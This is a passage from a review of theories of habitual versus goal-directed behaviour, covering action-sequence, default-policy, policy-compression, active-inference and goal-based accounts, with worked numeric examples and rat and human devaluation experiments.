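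Morris and Cushman (2019), in *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?*, found a weakness in this argument. A planner using sequences imitates a model-free learner only if every win looks the same, so that it records the win but not which machine produced it. They replaced wins and losses with scores from −5 to 5 points and gave each second-stage choice its own final screen. A planner should then be able to tell where its points came from and switch its first choice after an unusual transition. In simulations of 1,000 agents of each type, sequences no longer produced the model-free pattern.

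Across 96 participants with 125 trials each, a higher score still made people more likely to repeat their first choice, whichever way they had reached it (p < 0.0001). The same participants also showed Dezfouli and Balleine's signs of action sequences in their second choices and reaction times.

People might still have been carrying out a sequence automatically and ignoring the final screen, so Morris and Cushman ran a second experiment. Both first choices now had the same 20% chance of leading to a third screen. A score there gave no reason to prefer either first choice, so a planner should ignore it. They recruited 300 people and analysed 197; most of those excluded said they hadn't believed the rules. Participants were more likely to repeat their first choice after a good score on the third screen, which is the model-free pattern. But they showed signs of repeating a whole sequence only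 after the usual transitions, where a planner would have had reason to repeat it. If they had been choosing sequences automatically, those signs should have appeared after the third screen too.

The results count against the claim that sequences account for all apparently model-free choice in people. They support the rest of Dezfouli and Balleine's account, since people did use sequences and seemed to select them by planning. One weakness is that when Morris and Cushman fitted models to every trial of the first experiment, a model without sequences did nearly as well as the best one. Another is that someone planning with mistaken beliefs about the task could also look model-free, for instance if they thought that a key that had just led to the third screen was more likely to do so again.

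The experiments also provide little evidence about why an overtrained rat presses a lever for a food pellet it no longer values. Morris and Cushman did not overtrain participants or devalue any outcome between training and test, and they assumed that model-free learning corresponds to habit.

### Fluent sequences and habits

Action sequences and habits seem to depend on some of the same brain circuits. Neurons in the dorsolateral striatum, which overtrained rats need for their habits, change their activity at the first and last press of a practised sequence. But when Desmurget and Turner silenced the main output of this part of the striatum, practised sequences did not slow down. Dezfouli and Balleine reply that blocking the output would cause errors without returning control to the planner.

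A well-practised sequence can still be goal-directed. *Action-sequence learning, habits and automaticity in obsessive-compulsive disorder* reports a study in which people with and without the disorder practised finger sequences on a smartphone for a month, until the movements were automatic. When they later chose between sequences with different-sized rewards, both groups' choices appeared goal-directed. A reviewer objected to calling the sequences habits, and the researchers settled on "procedural habits". The result is unsurprising on the sequence account, because a planner that chooses between whole sequences should be sensitive to the reward at the end of each one.

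*Habit formation viewed as structural change in the behavioral network* argues that chunking is difficult to apply when a rat can press a lever whenever it likes, because nothing marks where a trial starts or ends. Dezfouli and Balleine treat all the presses needed for one pellet as a single unit, but leave open how that unit forms and why interval schedules produce habits more readily than ratio schedules.

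### What a sequence leaves out

A sequence is policy-specific because it fixes a series of responses that suited the conditions of training. The rat in the earlier example, which presses to open a door and always turns left, may come to store "press, then turn left" as a sequence. The value of turning right can't be worked out from the sequence's total value. A rat that stored a separate value for each turn would at least choose again at the door, but a rat running the sequence turns left without looking.

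Rats in a T-shaped maze show this kind of rigidity. Experimenters train them to turn right for food, then start them from the opposite side of the room. Moderately trained rats turn left, towards the place where the food was, but overtrained rats still turn right and end up in the wrong arm.

The account also predicts that an animal placed in the middle of a sequence will not behave habitually, because it can start the sequence only from the state in which it learned to do so. The stimulus–response account predicts that the response will occur whenever its stimulus appears, however the animal reached that stimulus. The maze results fit Dezfouli and Balleine's prediction only if overtrained rats treat the two starting points as the same state.

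## Habits as a default policy that is costly to leave

A fixed sequence saves an animal the time it would take to check each step. Theories of default policies start instead from limited capacity. An agent that can't work out every choice afresh keeps a simple default policy, π₀, which summarises what it usually does. It can depart from π₀, but every departure carries a penalty. On this account, the rat keeps pressing for a worthless pellet if the penalty for changing its behaviour is greater than the gain.

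The agent chooses the policy π that maximises

Σₐ π(a)Q(a) − (1/β) D(π‖π₀)

The first term is the expected value of its choices. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far two probability distributions differ:

D(π‖π₀) = Σₐ π(a) ln[π(a) / π₀(a)]

The divergence is zero if the agent follows its default exactly, and large if it often takes actions that are rare under the default. Each unit of divergence carries a penalty of 1/β, so the penalty for departing from the default is small when β is high.

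At the best policy, shifting a little probability from one action to another can't raise the total. For this to hold, Q(a) − (1/β) ln[π(a)/π₀(a)] must be the same for every action. Rearranging gives

π(a) = π₀(a)e^(βQ(a)) / Σ_b π₀(b)e^(βQ(b))

If the default favours no action, π₀ cancels out and leaves the ordinary softmax rule.

Suppose a rat's default after training is to press the lever 90% of the time and pull the chain 10%. After devaluation, pressing is worth 0 and pulling 0.8. If β is 1, the lever has a weight of 0.9 and the chain 0.1 × e^0.8 = 0.22, so the rat still presses 80% of the time. If β is 5, the chain's weight is 0.1 × e^4 = 5.46, and the rat presses 14% of the time.

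| Default chance of pressing | After devaluation, β = 1 | After devaluation, β = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 31% | 2% |
| 90% | 80% | 14% |
| 99% | 98% | 64% |

With a 90% default and β = 1, the penalty for switching entirely to the chain would be 2.3, almost three times what the chain is worth. With β = 5, the penalty would be 0.46.

The agent has the correct values in every cell of the table, and no arbitration rule switches control between systems. Insensitivity to devaluation is a matter of degree, which fits the graded results experimenters usually get. It depends on the cost of control, how strongly training has biased the default, and the stakes. For example, if the chain were worth 1.6 instead of 0.8, the rat with a 90% default and β = 1 would press 65% of the time instead of 80%.

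The formula takes the values as given. To respond to devaluation in an extinction test, the agent must already have used a model to work out that pressing is now worth 0. The objective explains why behaviour may not change even when the values are correct, but it doesn't explain how the agent arrives at those values.

### Compressing what the agent does

In *Understanding dual process cognition via the minimum description length principle*, Moskovitz, Miller and colleagues (2024) propose that an agent benefits from a simple default because it helps the agent learn new tasks. They borrow the minimum-description-length principle from statistics, which favours the model M of some data D that minimises

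L(M) + L(D | M)

Here L(M) is the number of bits needed to write down the model, and L(D | M) is the number needed to record how the data deviate from it. A model that fits every chance detail in the data takes too many bits to write down, and one that is too simple leaves too many deviations to record.

Moskovitz and colleagues treat the agent's actual policy as the data and its default policy as the model. The agent then maximises

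E[R] − λ[L(π₀) + L(π | π₀)]

where R is total reward and λ is the weight on description length. The last term is the divergence from the default, as before. The theory adds L(π₀), a penalty on the complexity of the default itself.

The simulated agent has two recurrent neural networks, which carry information forward from one moment to the next. The networks are the same size and receive the same inputs (the current observation, the previous action and the previous reward). The control network chooses every action and learns from reward, with a penalty for diverging from the default network. The default network learns only to reproduce the control network's action probabilities. Noise in its connections limits how much information it can hold, and the complexity penalty is smaller when there is more noise.

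This is close to the repetition account, in which habit strength moves towards whichever action the animal has just taken. The default network instead learns the control network's action probabilities. If the control network presses with probability 0.73, the default's target is 0.73 on every trial, whereas habit strength moves towards 1 after a press and towards 0 otherwise. Both end up near 0.73. The complexity penalty is a bigger difference between the two accounts, because it determines which features of a situation a habit can depend on.

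Moskovitz and colleagues demonstrated the effect in a navigation task where a cue in each episode indicated which of two goals to reach, and one goal came up 90% of the time. After 30,000 episodes, the complete agent could reach either goal, but when they removed the control network, the agent always went to the common one. The default network had received the cue throughout training but had learned to ignore it.

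They compare this with a report of prefrontal damage that impaired navigation to unfamiliar goals. Failed attempts often ended at familiar places, but frequent reminders of the goal improved performance. Reminders wouldn't help an agent that had lost its control network, so the damage probably did something less drastic than remove that network.

Another simulation tested the claim about new tasks. Agents spent 40,000 episodes learning to reach goals arranged like the dark squares of a chessboard, and then had to reach goals on the light squares. Agents with the complexity penalty found a shortest route in fewer trials than those without it.

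### Simulating a change in contingency

The preprint, *A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control* (Moskovitz, Miller and colleagues, 2023), describes the contingency simulations in detail. At first, pressing a lever had a 50% chance of earning a reward of 1, while "leisure" always earned 0.1. After 100 to 2,000 trials, pressing stopped earning a reward, and the agent had another 750 trials. In an omission version, leisure now also had a 50% chance of earning the reward of 1. In the version that Moskovitz and colleagues call contingency degradation, leisure still earned 0.1.

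The agent went on pressing for longer when its initial training had been longer. After little training, the control network adapted quickly, but after more training the default network had also come to favour pressing, so the control network was penalized for doing anything else. Removing the default network weakened the effect. Inactivating the dorsolateral striatum likewise makes overtrained rats more sensitive to a changed contingency.

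The second version is closer to extinction than to the usual degradation procedure, because the larger reward disappears. In the usual procedure, with a free pellet on every trial, pulling the chain is worth 0.8 more than pressing, the same difference as after devaluation. In the formula for the default policy, only differences in value affect the choice, so a rat with a 90% default should again press 80% or 14% of the time. If an animal is sensitive to devaluation but not to degradation, as rats with hippocampal lesions were, its default can't explain this pattern, which must come from what the animal knows about the contingency.

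Moskovitz and colleagues also simulated perseveration, using a task in which agents chose between two options whose chances of reward drifted over 3,000 trials. Agents with a default policy perseverated, as rats do in the same task, but agents that only maximised reward did not.

The results on the two-step task are less consistent. In this version of the task, the first choice led to its usual second stage 80% of the time, but the usual destinations sometimes swapped, and a cue showed which arrangement applied. An agent that plans has to combine this cue with where it was last rewarded. A policy that ignores the cue is simpler, so the complexity penalty should push the default network towards the model-free pattern while the control network plans.

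The simulations produced that division only under what Moskovitz and colleagues call "carefully-chosen parameterizations". They searched 54 combinations of three settings: the penalty for divergence, the penalty for complexity and the scale of reward. Most combinations gave mixed patterns, and either network could look model-based, model-free or perseverative. Moskovitz and colleagues regard this as a strength, because people and animals show mixed patterns too. But a theory compatible with almost any pattern gains little support from whichever one experimenters find.

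### Limiting how much actions depend on the situation

Lai and Gershman's theory of policy compression, which they set out in 2021, places the limit elsewhere. An agent has only so much capacity to make its actions depend on its state. The theory measures this dependence by the mutual information between states and actions, called policy complexity:

I(S; A) = Σₛ P(s) Σₐ π(a | s) ln[π(a | s) / P(a)]

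P(s) is how often each state occurs, and P(a) is how often the agent takes each action across all states. An agent that does the same thing everywhere has a policy complexity of zero. *Human decision making balances reward maximization and policy compression* gives the best policy under such a limit:

π(a | s) ∝ P(a)e^(βQ(s, a))

This is the formula for the default policy, with the agent's own average behaviour in place of π₀. When β is low, actions hardly depend on the state.

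The default is the agent's average behaviour over states. If the chamber with the lever and the chain is the only state, that average is the agent's behaviour there, so no policy diverges from the default or uses any of the agent's capacity. The theory therefore makes the odd prediction that, after devaluation, the best compressed policy is always to pull the chain, however small the agent's capacity.

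A compressed policy can ignore devaluation when there are several states. Suppose the pellets are good on nine days out of ten and spoiled on the tenth, and the rat can smell the difference. Pressing is worth 1 on good days and 0 on bad ones, and pulling the chain is always worth 0.8. A rat that always presses earns 0.90 on average, and one that responds perfectly to the smell earns 0.98 but needs a policy complexity of 0.33. If β is 1, the penalty for that complexity is 0.33, which is more than the gain of 0.08, and the best policy is to press every day, even for spoiled pellets. If β is 5, the penalty falls to 0.065, and the best policy is to press 94% of the time on good days and 10% on bad ones.

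The theory can explain why an animal ignores a rare event. To explain why a well-trained rat keeps pressing a lever after a lasting change, the theory needs a further assumption, such as that the rat updates its average behaviour slowly. This slowly changing average is again similar to habit strength.

According to *Policy complexity suppresses dopamine responses*, experiments have found the characteristic signs of compressed policies in people. Their choices are partly random, favour frequent actions, and depend on the number of states and how often each occurs. The theory treats perseveration as one result of the bias towards frequent actions.

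Policy compression has a single pathway from states to actions, whereas the minimum-description-length agent has a second network that can bypass the limits on the default policy. The lesion experiments on rats favour two pathways.

### Habits as prior beliefs

The formula for the default policy also has the form of Bayes' rule, which multiplies a prior belief by new evidence. Here π₀ is the prior, e^(βQ) corresponds to the evidence, and π is the posterior, or updated belief. On this reading, a habit is an expectation about one's own behaviour, learned from experience.

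Active inference, a theory associated with Karl Friston, extends the idea to perception and learning. In this theory, an agent minimises variational free energy, which combines prediction errors with departures from prior beliefs. Friston and colleagues' 2016 paper *Active inference and learning* treats habits as the aspects of goal-directed behaviour that stay constant. The agent tests the hypothesis that the best move from each state is the same whatever the time or context, and forms a habit if its experience supports the hypothesis.

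*Everything is connected* describes a simpler version in which the agent counts its choices. The options it counts are whole plans of action, and each time it picks a plan, that plan's count goes up by one, whatever the outcome. If pressing and pulling both start with a count of c, the prior for pressing after n presses in a row is

π₀(press) = (c + n) / (2c + n)

With c = 1, eight presses bring the prior to 90%. With c = 100, it takes 800.

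In the model of Schwöbel and colleagues (2021), the agent keeps separate counts for each context. A later paper in this line of work, *Joint modeling of choices and reaction times based on Bayesian contextual behavioral control*, adds that the agent may have to infer its context from cues. If the cues are ambiguous, the agent is unsure which rules apply, and habit and goal can conflict. The model offers an explanation for why Bouton's rats pressed out of habit in the chamber where they had trained but were goal-directed in one where they had never pressed. In an unfamiliar context the counts are low and even, so goals determine the choice. However, an unfamiliar food in the home cage also restored goal-directed control, and the model can explain that only if the food led the rats to infer a new context.

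Han, Doya and colleagues (2024), in *Synergizing habits and goals with variational Bayes*, place the prior over an internal variable that they call an intention. A habitual intention depends on what the agent currently sees, and a goal-directed one also depends on the outcome it is trying to reach. The agent acts on a weighted average of the two:

z = (z_h/σ_h² + z_g/σ_g²) / (1/σ_h² + 1/σ_g²)

where z_h and z_g are the habitual and goal-directed intentions, and σ_h and σ_g measure their uncertainty. With σ_h = 0.1 and σ_g = 0.3, the habit has 90% of the weight. Daw and colleagues' theory also favours the less uncertain system, but adopts its estimate outright instead of averaging. In Han and colleagues' model the agent stops planning once the combined intention is certain enough, which is why practised behaviour is faster.

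The experimenters tested the model on a simulated robot with a camera in a T-shaped maze, where the left exit gave a reward of 1,000 and the right exit 500. After 40,000 to 320,000 steps of training, they simulated devaluation by changing the robot's goal from an image of the left exit to one of the right. Over the next two trials, agents with 40,000 or 80,000 steps of training switched exits significantly more often than before, while the change was less clear in those with 160,000 or 320,000. Some agents approached the left exit first and then turned back. The test shows that a strong prior can override a correct goal. But because the experimenters supplied the new goal, it leaves out part of what a devaluation test measures, which is whether the agent can work out a new goal when an outcome loses its value.

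When the agents kept learning after the left exit stopped giving rewards, those with longer training took longer to adapt. Habit was only part of the reason. After the change, their habitual intentions became less certain than those of agents with shorter training, so they relied more on the goal-directed system, which was also slow to adjust. Han and colleagues suggest that the penalty for divergence had kept that system close to the habit.

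### Predictions that separate the accounts

An experimenter could separate description length from policy compression by varying a rule's complexity while holding mutual information constant. Suppose a light is red or green and a tone is high or low, with all four combinations equally common. One rat should press whenever the light is red. Another should press when the light is red and the tone is high, or the light is green and the tone is low. Both rats press half the time, and the cues fully determine when, so the two policies have the same mutual information, but the second rule takes longer to describe. Moskovitz and colleagues' theory predicts that the default will absorb the first rule more easily, making that rule habitual sooner, while policy compression predicts no difference.

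Policy compression predicts that the frequency of a situation will affect behaviour in other situations. If days with spoiled pellets became more common, the rat should respond to the smell more often on each of those days, even if the pellets and the chain kept the same value. A default specific to one chamber would not produce this effect.

Under the counting models, unlike the others, overtraining should keep making a habit harder to reverse long after the behaviour itself has stopped changing, unless the counts fade with time. A rat that has pressed 800 times in a row must pull the chain 800 times before its counts are equal, and after 8,000 presses it needs 8,000 pulls. With Miller and colleagues' rule and a learning rate of 0.01, about 69 pulls would be enough in either case.

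In active inference, animals also deliberate to gain information. *Active Inference, epistemic value, and vicarious trial and error* simulates a maze-running agent that considers its options in advance only during the first few trials. It stops when it has resolved its uncertainty about the context and starts again when the contingencies change. Changing the model's parameters altered the timing of these shifts but not the overall pattern. Keramati and colleagues' theory also predicts that deliberation fades with practice, but in that theory deliberation helps only by improving the choice between available actions.

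Han and colleagues' model predicts that habits help with goals the agent has never pursued. They trained agents in a maze with equal rewards at both exits, stopped all learning, and then set new goals, such as reaching a point in the middle or seeing as much red as possible. The agents usually succeeded because they searched for plans close to their habits instead of trying every possible movement. Han and colleagues acknowledge that, for the same reason, the agents may fail to reach places their habits never take them.

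If departing from the default has a real cost, an agent should also avoid situations that require it. For example, a rat might face two chambers in which the pellets are worth 0 and the chain 0.8. In the first it has a 90% default of pressing, and in the second it has no habit. With β = 5, the best policy is worth 0.37 in the first chamber and 0.67 in the second, after subtracting the cost of control, so the rat should prefer the second even though both offer the same food. People tend to avoid versions of a task in which they must often override an automatic response, and Moskovitz and colleagues' agent shows the same preference. The human preference is only weak evidence for a default policy, since people avoid many kinds of mental effort.

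### A reason for habits without a mechanism

All these accounts derive habits from an objective that an agent might optimise, so they mainly explain why habits would be worth having. The shared objective doesn't determine how an animal learns its default policy or where the brain stores it. Moskovitz and colleagues do not claim that their two networks map directly onto specific brain regions. The dopamine paper calls the neural basis of policy compression an open question and considers whether prediction errors include a penalty for complexity.

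Theorists who specify how the default forms usually have the agent copy or count its own choices, so most evidence for such a default is equally good evidence for habit as repetition. One exception is *Habits and Goals in Synergy* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the intention model. It kept the prior fixed, so all the learning happened in the networks that turn intentions into actions. The term "prior" can therefore refer to quite different mechanisms.

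Moskovitz and colleagues must also explain why long training makes an agent slower to adapt if a default policy helps it adapt to new tasks. They reply that the default helps on average, but that past experience misleads the agent in a reversal after long training. This is reasonable, but it means that no single harmful habit counts against the theory. A fair test would have to cover the range of tasks an animal normally faces.

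The other main objection is that researchers can choose β to fit the data. If a rat presses 80% of the time after devaluation, a default of 90% with β = 1 explains it, but so does a default of 99% with β = 4. Measuring how often the rat pressed before devaluation helps, because it would have pressed 92% of the time under the first explanation and more than 99% under the second. Even then, β always appears multiplied by Q, so halving β has the same effect as halving every value. An experimenter therefore can't tell a high cost of control from a weak interest in the food without measuring one of them separately.

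The minimum-description-length theory has more settings to choose. In its classical form, the two parts of a description need no weights because both are measured in bits. Moskovitz and colleagues' networks only approximate those lengths, so each part needs a weight. Most of their simulations use a complexity weight of 1, which also gave the shortest total description in their preprint. But the clean division between model-based and model-free patterns in the two-step task appeared at a weight of 100, so it came from an agent with a much simpler default policy than minimizing description length seems to require.

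Researchers can reduce this freedom by changing an agent's capacity and predicting the result in advance. *Action subsampling supports policy compression in large action spaces* proposes doing this with deadlines, since earlier work found that people take longer to carry out complex policies. Under a shorter deadline, people's choices should depend less on the situation and earn less reward. People should also more often choose an action that is fairly good in every situation.

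## The view that apparent habits are goal-directed

The accounts so far all explain the rat's pressing by adding something to a planner that assigns the pellets a low value, such as a second controller, a fixed sequence of actions or a penalty for departing from a default. Some psychologists doubt that these additions are needed. Kruglanski and Szumowska (2020), in *Habitual Behavior Is Goal-Driven*, argue that even well-practised behaviour responds to how much a goal is worth and how likely the behaviour is to achieve it. It may respond slowly because people pay less attention to the consequences of a routine. If the behaviour continues after its original goal is gone, they think it probably serves a different one.

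De Houwer (2019) makes a more cautious case in *On How Definitions of Habits Can Complicate Habit Research*. He accepts that a change in behaviour after devaluation is good evidence that a goal was involved, but denies that a lack of change is good evidence that no goal was involved.

### Belief times value, summed over outcomes

An action usually has several outcomes. When each choice ends the trial, a goal-directed agent values an action at

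V(a) = Σₒ P(o | a) u(o)

where the sum covers everything the agent thinks the action might bring about. P(o | a) is now what the agent believes, which may be wrong. Devaluing the pellets changes one u(o) in this sum. If the rat then presses as before, it is ignoring outcomes only if the pellets really did lose their worth, its beliefs were up to date, and no other outcome was hiding the change.

In the lever-and-chain example, with β = 5, the rat presses 73% of the time. If a large meal of pellets lowers their value only from 1 to 0.9, a fully goal-directed rat will still press 62% of the time, and an experiment with ten rats in each group could easily miss the difference.

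An outdated belief can have the same effect. If a free pellet now arrives on every trial, the rat would do better to pull the chain. But a rat that hasn't noticed the pellets that come when it pulls the chain will value the two actions as before and go on pressing 73% of the time. Kruglanski and Szumowska's point about attention is one reason long training might make such outdated beliefs more common.

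Pressing may also serve a second goal. Suppose the rat enjoys gnawing the lever and does so whenever it presses.

| Worth of gnawing | Chance of pressing before devaluation | Chance of pressing after devaluation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73% | 2% |
| 1 | 99.8% | 73% |
| 2 | Over 99.9% | 99.8% |

In the bottom row, the pellets have lost all their value and the rat knows it, but it presses almost as often as before because it still values gnawing the lever. If the experimenter also coated the lever with something bitter, so that gnawing had no value, pressing would fall to 2%.

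This explanation requires strong assumptions about real rats. If gnawing mattered that much, rats that had never earned a pellet should press the lever just as eagerly. Moderately trained rats do press less after devaluation, so the second goal would also have to become more important with training.

### Changing the outcome people care about

De Houwer, Tanaka and colleagues (2018), in *Kicking the habit*, propose that a valid test of habit must be sensitive enough and must target the outcomes that might control the behaviour. They apply the second condition to a computer task in which people press a left or right key to produce pictures of fruit, some of which are worth points. In the usual test, some fruits stop being worth points, and researchers call people habitual if they keep pressing for those fruits.

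De Houwer and colleagues suspected that people were working for the points and paying little attention to which fruit came with them. In three experiments, they told participants that the responses that had earned points no longer would, and that the opposite responses now would. Participants switched responses, even on the items designed to produce habits.

The new test also differed from the original in reversing all the values at once and deducting points for wrong responses. Participants may have found it easier to reverse everything than to remember which fruits had lost their value, and they had more reason to be careful. The experiments are good evidence that people knew about outcomes the original test had not changed, but they don't show that this knowledge controlled behaviour in the original test.

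De Houwer applies the same reasoning to an experiment by Neal and colleagues (2011). People who often ate popcorn at the cinema ate it even when it was stale, while people who rarely ate it there ate less of the stale popcorn. De Houwer suggests that for regular popcorn eaters a film may feel incomplete without it, so they put up with the taste. He offers this as a possibility that needs testing.

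### How thoroughly the outcome was devalued

Eder and Dignath's review, *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action*, covers experiments on cue-triggered responses that provide evidence about how sensitive the tests are. For example, a rat learns that a light signals pellets and a tone signals sucrose. It separately learns to press a lever for pellets and pull a chain for sucrose. In a later test without rewards, the rat presses the lever more when the light is on, although it never had the chance to press during the light before. Psychologists call this Pavlovian-to-instrumental transfer.

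In many of these experiments, devaluation left the effect of the cue intact. Rats worked less overall for a food that had made them ill, but its cue still increased the response that produced it. Tobacco cues likewise kept their effect on smokers who had just had a cigarette. But these smokers still made the tobacco response more than 40% of the time, and they knew they would want another cigarette later.

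Stronger devaluation did more to reduce the effect of cues on responding. Eder and Dignath trained people to earn two lemonades and then spoiled one with a bad-tasting additive. When participants had to drink the lemonade they earned immediately after each test block, the cue for the spoiled lemonade stopped increasing responses for it. When they could take the drinks away in bottles, the cue lost its effect in the first block but regained it in the second. Colwill and Rescorla found something similar in rats. Pairing sucrose with illness in the usual way did not remove the cue's effect, but the pairing did remove it when they put the sucrose directly into the rats' mouths, so the rats couldn't refuse it.

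These results support De Houwer's warning about weak tests, but Eder and Dignath do not conclude that the responses were goal-directed. If the cue's effect depended on the outcome's current worth, partly devaluing the outcome should have partly weakened the effect, and doubling the outcome's worth should have strengthened it. In an experiment with fictitious currencies, making a currency worthless weakened the effect, but doubling a currency's worth made no difference.

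Eder and Dignath think that the cue triggers the response whatever the outcome is worth, and that people suppress the response when doing so is worth the effort. This resembles a default policy that takes effort to override. They acknowledge that they developed the explanation after seeing the results. The explanation predicts that the cue's effect should return when suppressing the response becomes more demanding, however bad the outcome is. The experiments are only indirect evidence about ordinary habits, because the cue works through its association with the outcome and not because people have repeatedly made the response in its presence.

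### One decision with a head start

*A Sequential Sampling Approach to the Integration of Habits and Goals*, by Zhang, van Wissen and colleagues, takes an intermediate position. In their model, habits and goals are learned separately but feed into a single decision, so the model needs no arbiter to divide control between them.

The agent's preference for each response builds up in small steps, and it makes whichever response first reaches a threshold. Past choices determine where each preference starts:

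P₀ = θH

where H is habit strength, which grows by Miller and colleagues' value-free rule, and θ is a scaling factor. At each step the agent considers one of its goals, and preferences change according to

Pₜ = SPₜ₋₁ + Vₜ

Here Vₜ measures how well each response serves the goal under consideration, and S makes preferences fade slightly and compete with each other. The agent considers goals more often when they are important and attainable. After the food is devalued, the agent rarely considers food as a goal.

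Suppose the threshold is 1, θ is 1, and preferences neither fade nor compete. After devaluation, the preference for the chain grows by 0.3 per step and the preference for the lever by only 0.02. If the habit strengths are 0.70 for the lever and 0.30 for the chain, the chain preference reaches the threshold in 3 steps and the lever preference would need 15, so the rat pulls the chain. If the habit strengths are 0.95 and 0.05, the lever preference reaches the threshold in 3 steps and the chain preference would need 4, so the rat presses the lever.

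The simulated agents had ten goals that no available response could satisfy, such as mating in an empty cage. After devaluation, when food no longer mattered, they considered these goals more often. They were never quite certain that pressing the lever couldn't serve these goals, so considering them gave the lever small gains, which pushed a strong habit over the threshold.

Zhang and colleagues simulated three kinds of experiment, with 500 runs in each.

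- In ordinary devaluation, agents trained for 40 trials pressed much less for devalued food. After 240 trials, pressing declined almost in parallel in the devalued and control groups.
- With two levers and two foods, each habit strength stayed near 0.5, and the agents turned away from the devalued food even after long training. Kosaki and Dickinson's rats did the same.
- When the rewarded responses swapped, agents took more than 100 trials to adapt, compared with about 30 when the experimenters switched off habit learning. Decisions became faster with practice and slower after the swap, as in people.

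The head start alone did not make the agents insensitive to devaluation. They also had to be uncertain about what their actions might achieve, and the amount of training mattered only when the setting for this uncertainty was between about 0.05 and 0.15. Below that range, even overtrained agents adjusted to devaluation, and above it, even moderately trained ones did not. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people in a laboratory have little such uncertainty, since they know that pressing a key won't satisfy goals unrelated to the experiment. That could help explain why habits are hard to produce in people. The modellers also had to remove a standard component that compares each option with its rivals, because it eliminated the devaluation effect.

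They have not fitted the model to experimental data or compared its fit with that of other models. They expect its choices alone to be hard to distinguish from those of a model whose arbiter averages the two controllers. Decision times could help, because the model predicts that a person who mistakenly makes the habitual response after devaluation will make it more slowly than before. In the example, if the lever had gained 0.3 per step before devaluation, the well-trained rat would have pressed after one step instead of three.

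### The reply from habit researchers

Wood, Mazar and Neal argue for a separate habit process in *Habits and Goals in Human Behavior*, though they agree that habits often serve people's goals. Someone who always fastens a seatbelt is safer for it, but doesn't have to think about safety, even unconsciously, each time.

Critics of this view reply that researchers have looked for some of the hidden goals it proposes. In a study by Lin and colleagues (2016), hungry people practised choosing carrots when an abstract image appeared, and were later offered a choice between carrots and M&Ms. Those with extensive practice chose carrots more often when the image was on the screen, and measures of their implicit attitudes to the two foods did not explain the effect. An arbitrary image is unlikely to change what someone wants to eat, although participants might have taken it as an instruction to choose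 carrots.

The popcorn experiment is less decisive. Neal and colleagues measured hunger and liking for the popcorn, and neither explained why regular popcorn eaters ate it stale. Wood and colleagues argue that if these people had valued the stale popcorn, they would have said they liked it more. But someone can dislike the taste and still feel that a film is incomplete without popcorn. In a second study, people watched music videos in a darkened meeting room, and even the regular popcorn eaters ate less when it was stale. Wood and colleagues conclude that the habit needed the cinema to trigger it. De Houwer's explanation predicts the same result, because people in a meeting room have no cinema experience to complete.

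They also reanalysed reaction times from De Houwer and colleagues' three experiments. Participants had switched to the newly correct responses, but if they had to suppress an old habit first, they should have been slower on the items designed to produce habits. They were about 200 milliseconds slower on these items at first, and the gap closed over 36 trials. People also revert to old responses in experiments that make them answer very quickly.

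*Reasons to Remain Critical About the Literature on Habits* (De Houwer, Buabang and colleagues, 2023) calls the reanalysis misleading and says that a more fine-grained analysis supports goal-directed accounts. The slower items may simply have been harder, and a comparison made only after the change can't rule that out. Wood and colleagues themselves note that participants had practised all the items extensively, so the comparison items might have become habits too.

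Evidence from brain lesions is a bigger problem for anyone who rejects a separate habit process altogether. Overtrained rats with damage to the dorsolateral striatum become sensitive to devaluation. A sceptic who attributes apparent habits to a hidden goal or an outdated belief would have to say that the damage removes the goal or corrects the belief, yet leaves the rat still wanting pellets that haven't been devalued.

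### Can a further goal always be proposed?

Wood and colleagues object mainly that the claim that all behaviour is goal-driven can't be refuted, because however many goals an experiment rules out, a theorist can suggest another. They quote De Houwer's phrase "irrefutable claim" as a proponent's admission of this. But De Houwer was warning researchers against relying on such a claim. He writes that if further studies don't support a proposed goal, they should accept that the behaviour is habitual and not insist that some goal must be behind it. His version of the sceptical view can therefore be refuted case by case.

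Kruglanski and Szumowska's version is harder to test. They attribute slips, such as driving to a familiar destination when one meant to go shopping, to a conflict between goals. In their account, the usual surroundings activate the old goal, which the driver then pursues unless they make an effort to suppress it. In *Are There Purposeless Behaviors?*, the science blogger Neuroskeptic (2020) finds this explanation elegant but asks whether it predicts anything that an account based on automatic responses would not.

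The view that apparent habits are goal-directed can be tested against a habit account if it names a specific goal. Wood and colleagues point out that people usually pursue a goal by whatever means are available, whereas a habit is tied to one response. Suppose a driver who meant to go shopping absent-mindedly heads for work and finds the usual road closed. If getting to work has become the active goal, the driver should look for another way there, but if the surroundings were only triggering a practised series of turns, the driver has no reason to. A theorist could reply that the goal was to take that particular road, but that goal predicts the same behaviour as a stimulus–response association, so this test could not distinguish them.

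## Does more training make behaviour insensitive to outcomes?

Most of the accounts predict that more training should make behaviour insensitive to outcomes. Depending on the account, long training lets rewards strengthen a stimulus–response association further, makes stored values more certain, raises habit strength, joins actions into sequences or sharpens a default policy. If apparent habits are goal-directed, extra training should matter only when it changes what the animal wants or believes.

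Adams found the predicted effect in rats in 1982. Moderately trained rats worked less for a food after it had lost its value, while overtrained rats worked as hard as before. Keramati and colleagues cite a long series of replications, and much of the lesion research takes the effect as its starting point.

### Exceptions in rats and mice

More training doesn't always mean less sensitivity. Iguchi and colleagues (2017), in *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning*, trained three groups of ten or eleven rats on an interval schedule for 2, 8 or 16 days. Before a three-minute extinction test, the rats spent an hour eating either the food they had worked for or ordinary chow. Only the rats with 8 days of training pressed the lever less after eating the food they had worked for. An experimenter could therefore conclude that training makes rats more or less goal-directed,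 depending on whether they compared 8 days with 2 or with 16. The insensitivity after 2 days can't come from long practice, but perhaps those rats had not yet learned what the lever produced.

Some rats stay sensitive to outcomes through very long training. In *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats*, rats pressed a lever for alcohol on a ratio schedule that rewarded about one press in three. Drinking alcohol beforehand still reduced their pressing after 50 sessions, and again after at least 100. Between the two tests, some rats became less sensitive and others more so. Ratio schedules favour goal-directed pressing, but most of the accounts predict a habit after 100 sessions on any schedule.

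The type of reward can matter as well. *Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity to Outcome Devaluation* compares rats that worked for sucrose with rats that worked for grain-based pellets. Both groups pressed at similar rates during training, but only the sucrose group became insensitive to devaluation. Each group had only five rats, so the result should be replicated before anyone builds a theory on it. None of the accounts obviously predicts this difference, since the similar rates of pressing suggest that the rats valued the two rewards about equally.

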